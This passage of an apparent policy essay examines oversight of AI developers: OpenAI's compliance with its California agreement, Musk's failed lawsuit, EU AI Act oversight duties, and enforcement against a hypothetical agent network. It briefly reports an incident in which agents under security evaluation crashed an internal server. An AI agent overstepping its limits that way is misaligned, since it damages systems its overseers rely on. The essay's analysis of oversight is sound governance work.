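| Separate directors | Within a year, one director besides the committee's chair serves only the nonprofit | Too early to judge (OpenAI met this on 9 September) |
| Independent directors | They form a majority of the company's board, which decides who counts as independent | Potentially noncompliant |
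| Company changes | The nonprofit must approve changes to the mission, major asset sales and other specified steps | Presumed compliant |
| Notice | The attorney general hears 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker nonprofit rights or a move out of California | Presumed compliant |
| Meetings | Senior company staff are available to the attorney general every quarter, and a nonprofit committee twice a year | Presumed compliant |
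| Public report | The company reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | Too early to judge |

The coalition could confirm compliance with only five of the 20 commitments. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. Its lawyers could not establish whether the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right was still in force. The attorney general is better placed, because OpenAI must supply that contract and any important amendments. But the public cannot know whether the attorney general has read them closely.

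OpenAI's best evidence that the committee can use its power is the May 2026 testimony of Kolter, the committee's chair. He said the committee had formally requested delays to model releases twice, that its requests for information had delayed other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. The power therefore works at least some of the time, but the length of the delays isn't public, so they may have had little effect on OpenAI.

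Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The coalition found no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Under the agreement, the nonprofit's board decides what the nonprofit reasonably needs if the two sides disagree, so it could add staff to the safety committee if there are too few. The obstacle is probably that most of its directors also run the company, which would have to pay for them.

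The coalition also argues that the Hugging Face break-in casts doubt on the commitment to consider only the mission. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the evaluations. These look like bad decisions, but they don't show that any director put profit first, or even knew about them. The commitment restricts what directors may consider, which is hard to check from outside. The agreement also doesn't specifically require OpenAI to report safety incidents, so the attorney general would learn of one through the quarterly meetings, the press or disclosures required by other laws.

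The agreement sets no fines. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general relied on OpenAI's statements being accurate and reserved all legal rights if they were not. Those rights could in principle include challenging the whole restructuring, but investors have since put money into the new company, and a court would hesitate to unwind it over a missing report. The attorney general had the most leverage before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed a promise not to object. Fixed penalties for smaller breaches would have preserved more of that leverage.

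### Musk's lawsuit and the limits of private enforcement

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued to enforce its mission. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" through their deal (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). By its terms, the California agreement doesn't decide anyone's rights in other litigation, so Musk's case went ahead.

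On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

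The case therefore left open whether a donor may enforce a nonprofit AI developer's mission, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* emphasises. Even a donor who sued in time might lose. The defence argued that the terms of Musk's gifts were too vague to create a charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

The three-year deadline is a serious obstacle when an organisation changes gradually. Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, so the limit barred his claim if he should have discovered the alleged breach before August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT appeared. A donor who sues at the first worrying sign has little evidence, but waiting for proof may mean missing the deadline. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such cases. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* reasonably concludes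 that the verdict shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals.

The lawsuit did succeed in uncovering information, though. It produced Kolter's testimony about the delays and Taylor's about the nonprofit's role. Critics had spent months asking OpenAI how its safety committee worked, and one day of sworn testimony from a witness answered part of that question. The *OpenAI Report Card* also credits the lawsuit with exposing directors' financial interests in OpenAI's business partners, including Sam Altman's stakes of more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies.

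### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of individual high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, but not of the boards above them. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, resist automation bias, reject or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

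Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also find the oversight rules poorly suited to agents, which companies buy so that people don't have to supervise each step.

Ruan claims that NetX would satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act in the settlement example, where a compliance agent sets aside six of 847 payment orders and records its reasoning for a human compliance team. A readable record helps, but Article 14 also requires that people be able to intervene while the system runs. Article 14 may not apply to this example, since the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include sanctions screening. Ruan acknowledges elsewhere that nobody has yet matched the governance agents to the Act's requirements.

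The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts. It can also order the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can trigger an investigation by sending the Commission an alert. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission can't remove a director, so it could force OpenAI to withdraw a model but not to add independent members to its safety committee.

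### Reaching the board of a token network

The AI Act could apply to NetX wherever it is based. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the Act covers providers anywhere that put AI on the EU market, as well as systems whose output people use there. But it is hard to find a duty in the Act that applies to the board. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply to the companies that provide those models, and NetX would probably build its agents on somebody else's model. The rules for high-risk systems apply mainly to those who make or use a system. A board that interprets a charter does neither, although the Foundation could have duties if it supplied a high-risk agent itself.

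California's charity law would apply to the Foundation only if the Foundation held charitable assets and had a sufficient connection to the state. The state would also have less leverage than it had over OpenAI, unless the Foundation needed its consent for something.

Regulators may have more influence through NetX's customers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for critical technology services to include rights of inspection and audit. If EU authorities designate a supplier as critical, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using its services. Losing every German bank as a customer would be hard for a board in the Cayman Islands to ignore, even though it could ignore a letter from a German regulator.

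Courts have also found ways to hold organisations liable when they seem to have no owner. In 2023 a US court ordered Ooki DAO, a decentralised trading organisation, to pay $643,542 after nobody appeared in court to defend it. The regulator had served the lawsuit through a help-chat box and an online forum. Software is harder to bring under legal control. In 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction the unchangeable programs of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency, because nobody could own or control them.

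With a human board, there are people whom a judge can order to reverse a decision, but the order works only if they are able to comply. If software enforces a clause that nobody can amend, fining the directors will not get anyone's money back.

### Outsiders who know less and have less time

One objection to relying on a regulator is that it would understand NetX even less than the directors do. An official who visits twice a year is unlikely to notice a subtle fault that sixty governance agents missed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to find the technical expertise to oversee agents, and that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay intervention.

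This is a strong objection to asking regulators to repeat the board's work, but it matters much less when they investigate the board itself. To find out whether a director owned tokens, opened the impact assessment or received a warning, regulators need bank records, emails and testimony, but little knowledge of how the agents work. They can also spend months on a few decisions, because they aren't responsible for the 1,500 matters that arrive each month. However, the money may be gone by the time such a slow investigation establishes what happened.

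Compulsory powers make the biggest difference. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes inviting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. These organisations probably understand the technology better than most regulators, but they need OpenAI's permission to be there. The US Federal Trade Commission, which doesn't need permission, served OpenAI and Anthropic with legal demands for documents about their safety incidents on 14 October, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. California is also investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

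Separate funding is useful for the same reason. Under the California agreement, the attorney general chooses the experts who review a major transaction, and the nonprofit pays them. This is better than relying on analysts the nonprofit chose, but it covers only transactions that require the 21-day notice. A similar clause for NetX should also cover safety incidents and disputed rulings.

Courts normally explain their decisions in public, so other people can learn from a case and criticise the judge. Supervision through private meetings doesn't allow this. No public record shows how often OpenAI has met California's attorney general or what they discussed, so voters can't tell whether the attorney general is doing the job.

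If investigations are rare, the penalties also need to be serious. If favouring the Foundation is worth €10 million and there is a 10% chance that an outsider will prove it, a fine has to exceed €100 million to make the favouritism unprofitable. The Foundation might be unable to pay that much, or might pay it out of customers' fees. Removing the directors responsible and barring them from similar posts would cost everyone else less and be harder for those directors to ignore.

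The attorneys general of California and Delaware are both elected, so the chain of oversight above OpenAI reaches voters, as Hurwicz wanted, but only those in two American states. The Brazilian trader whose payment NetX held up can't vote in either, and would have to hope that some official had both the authority and a reason to help.
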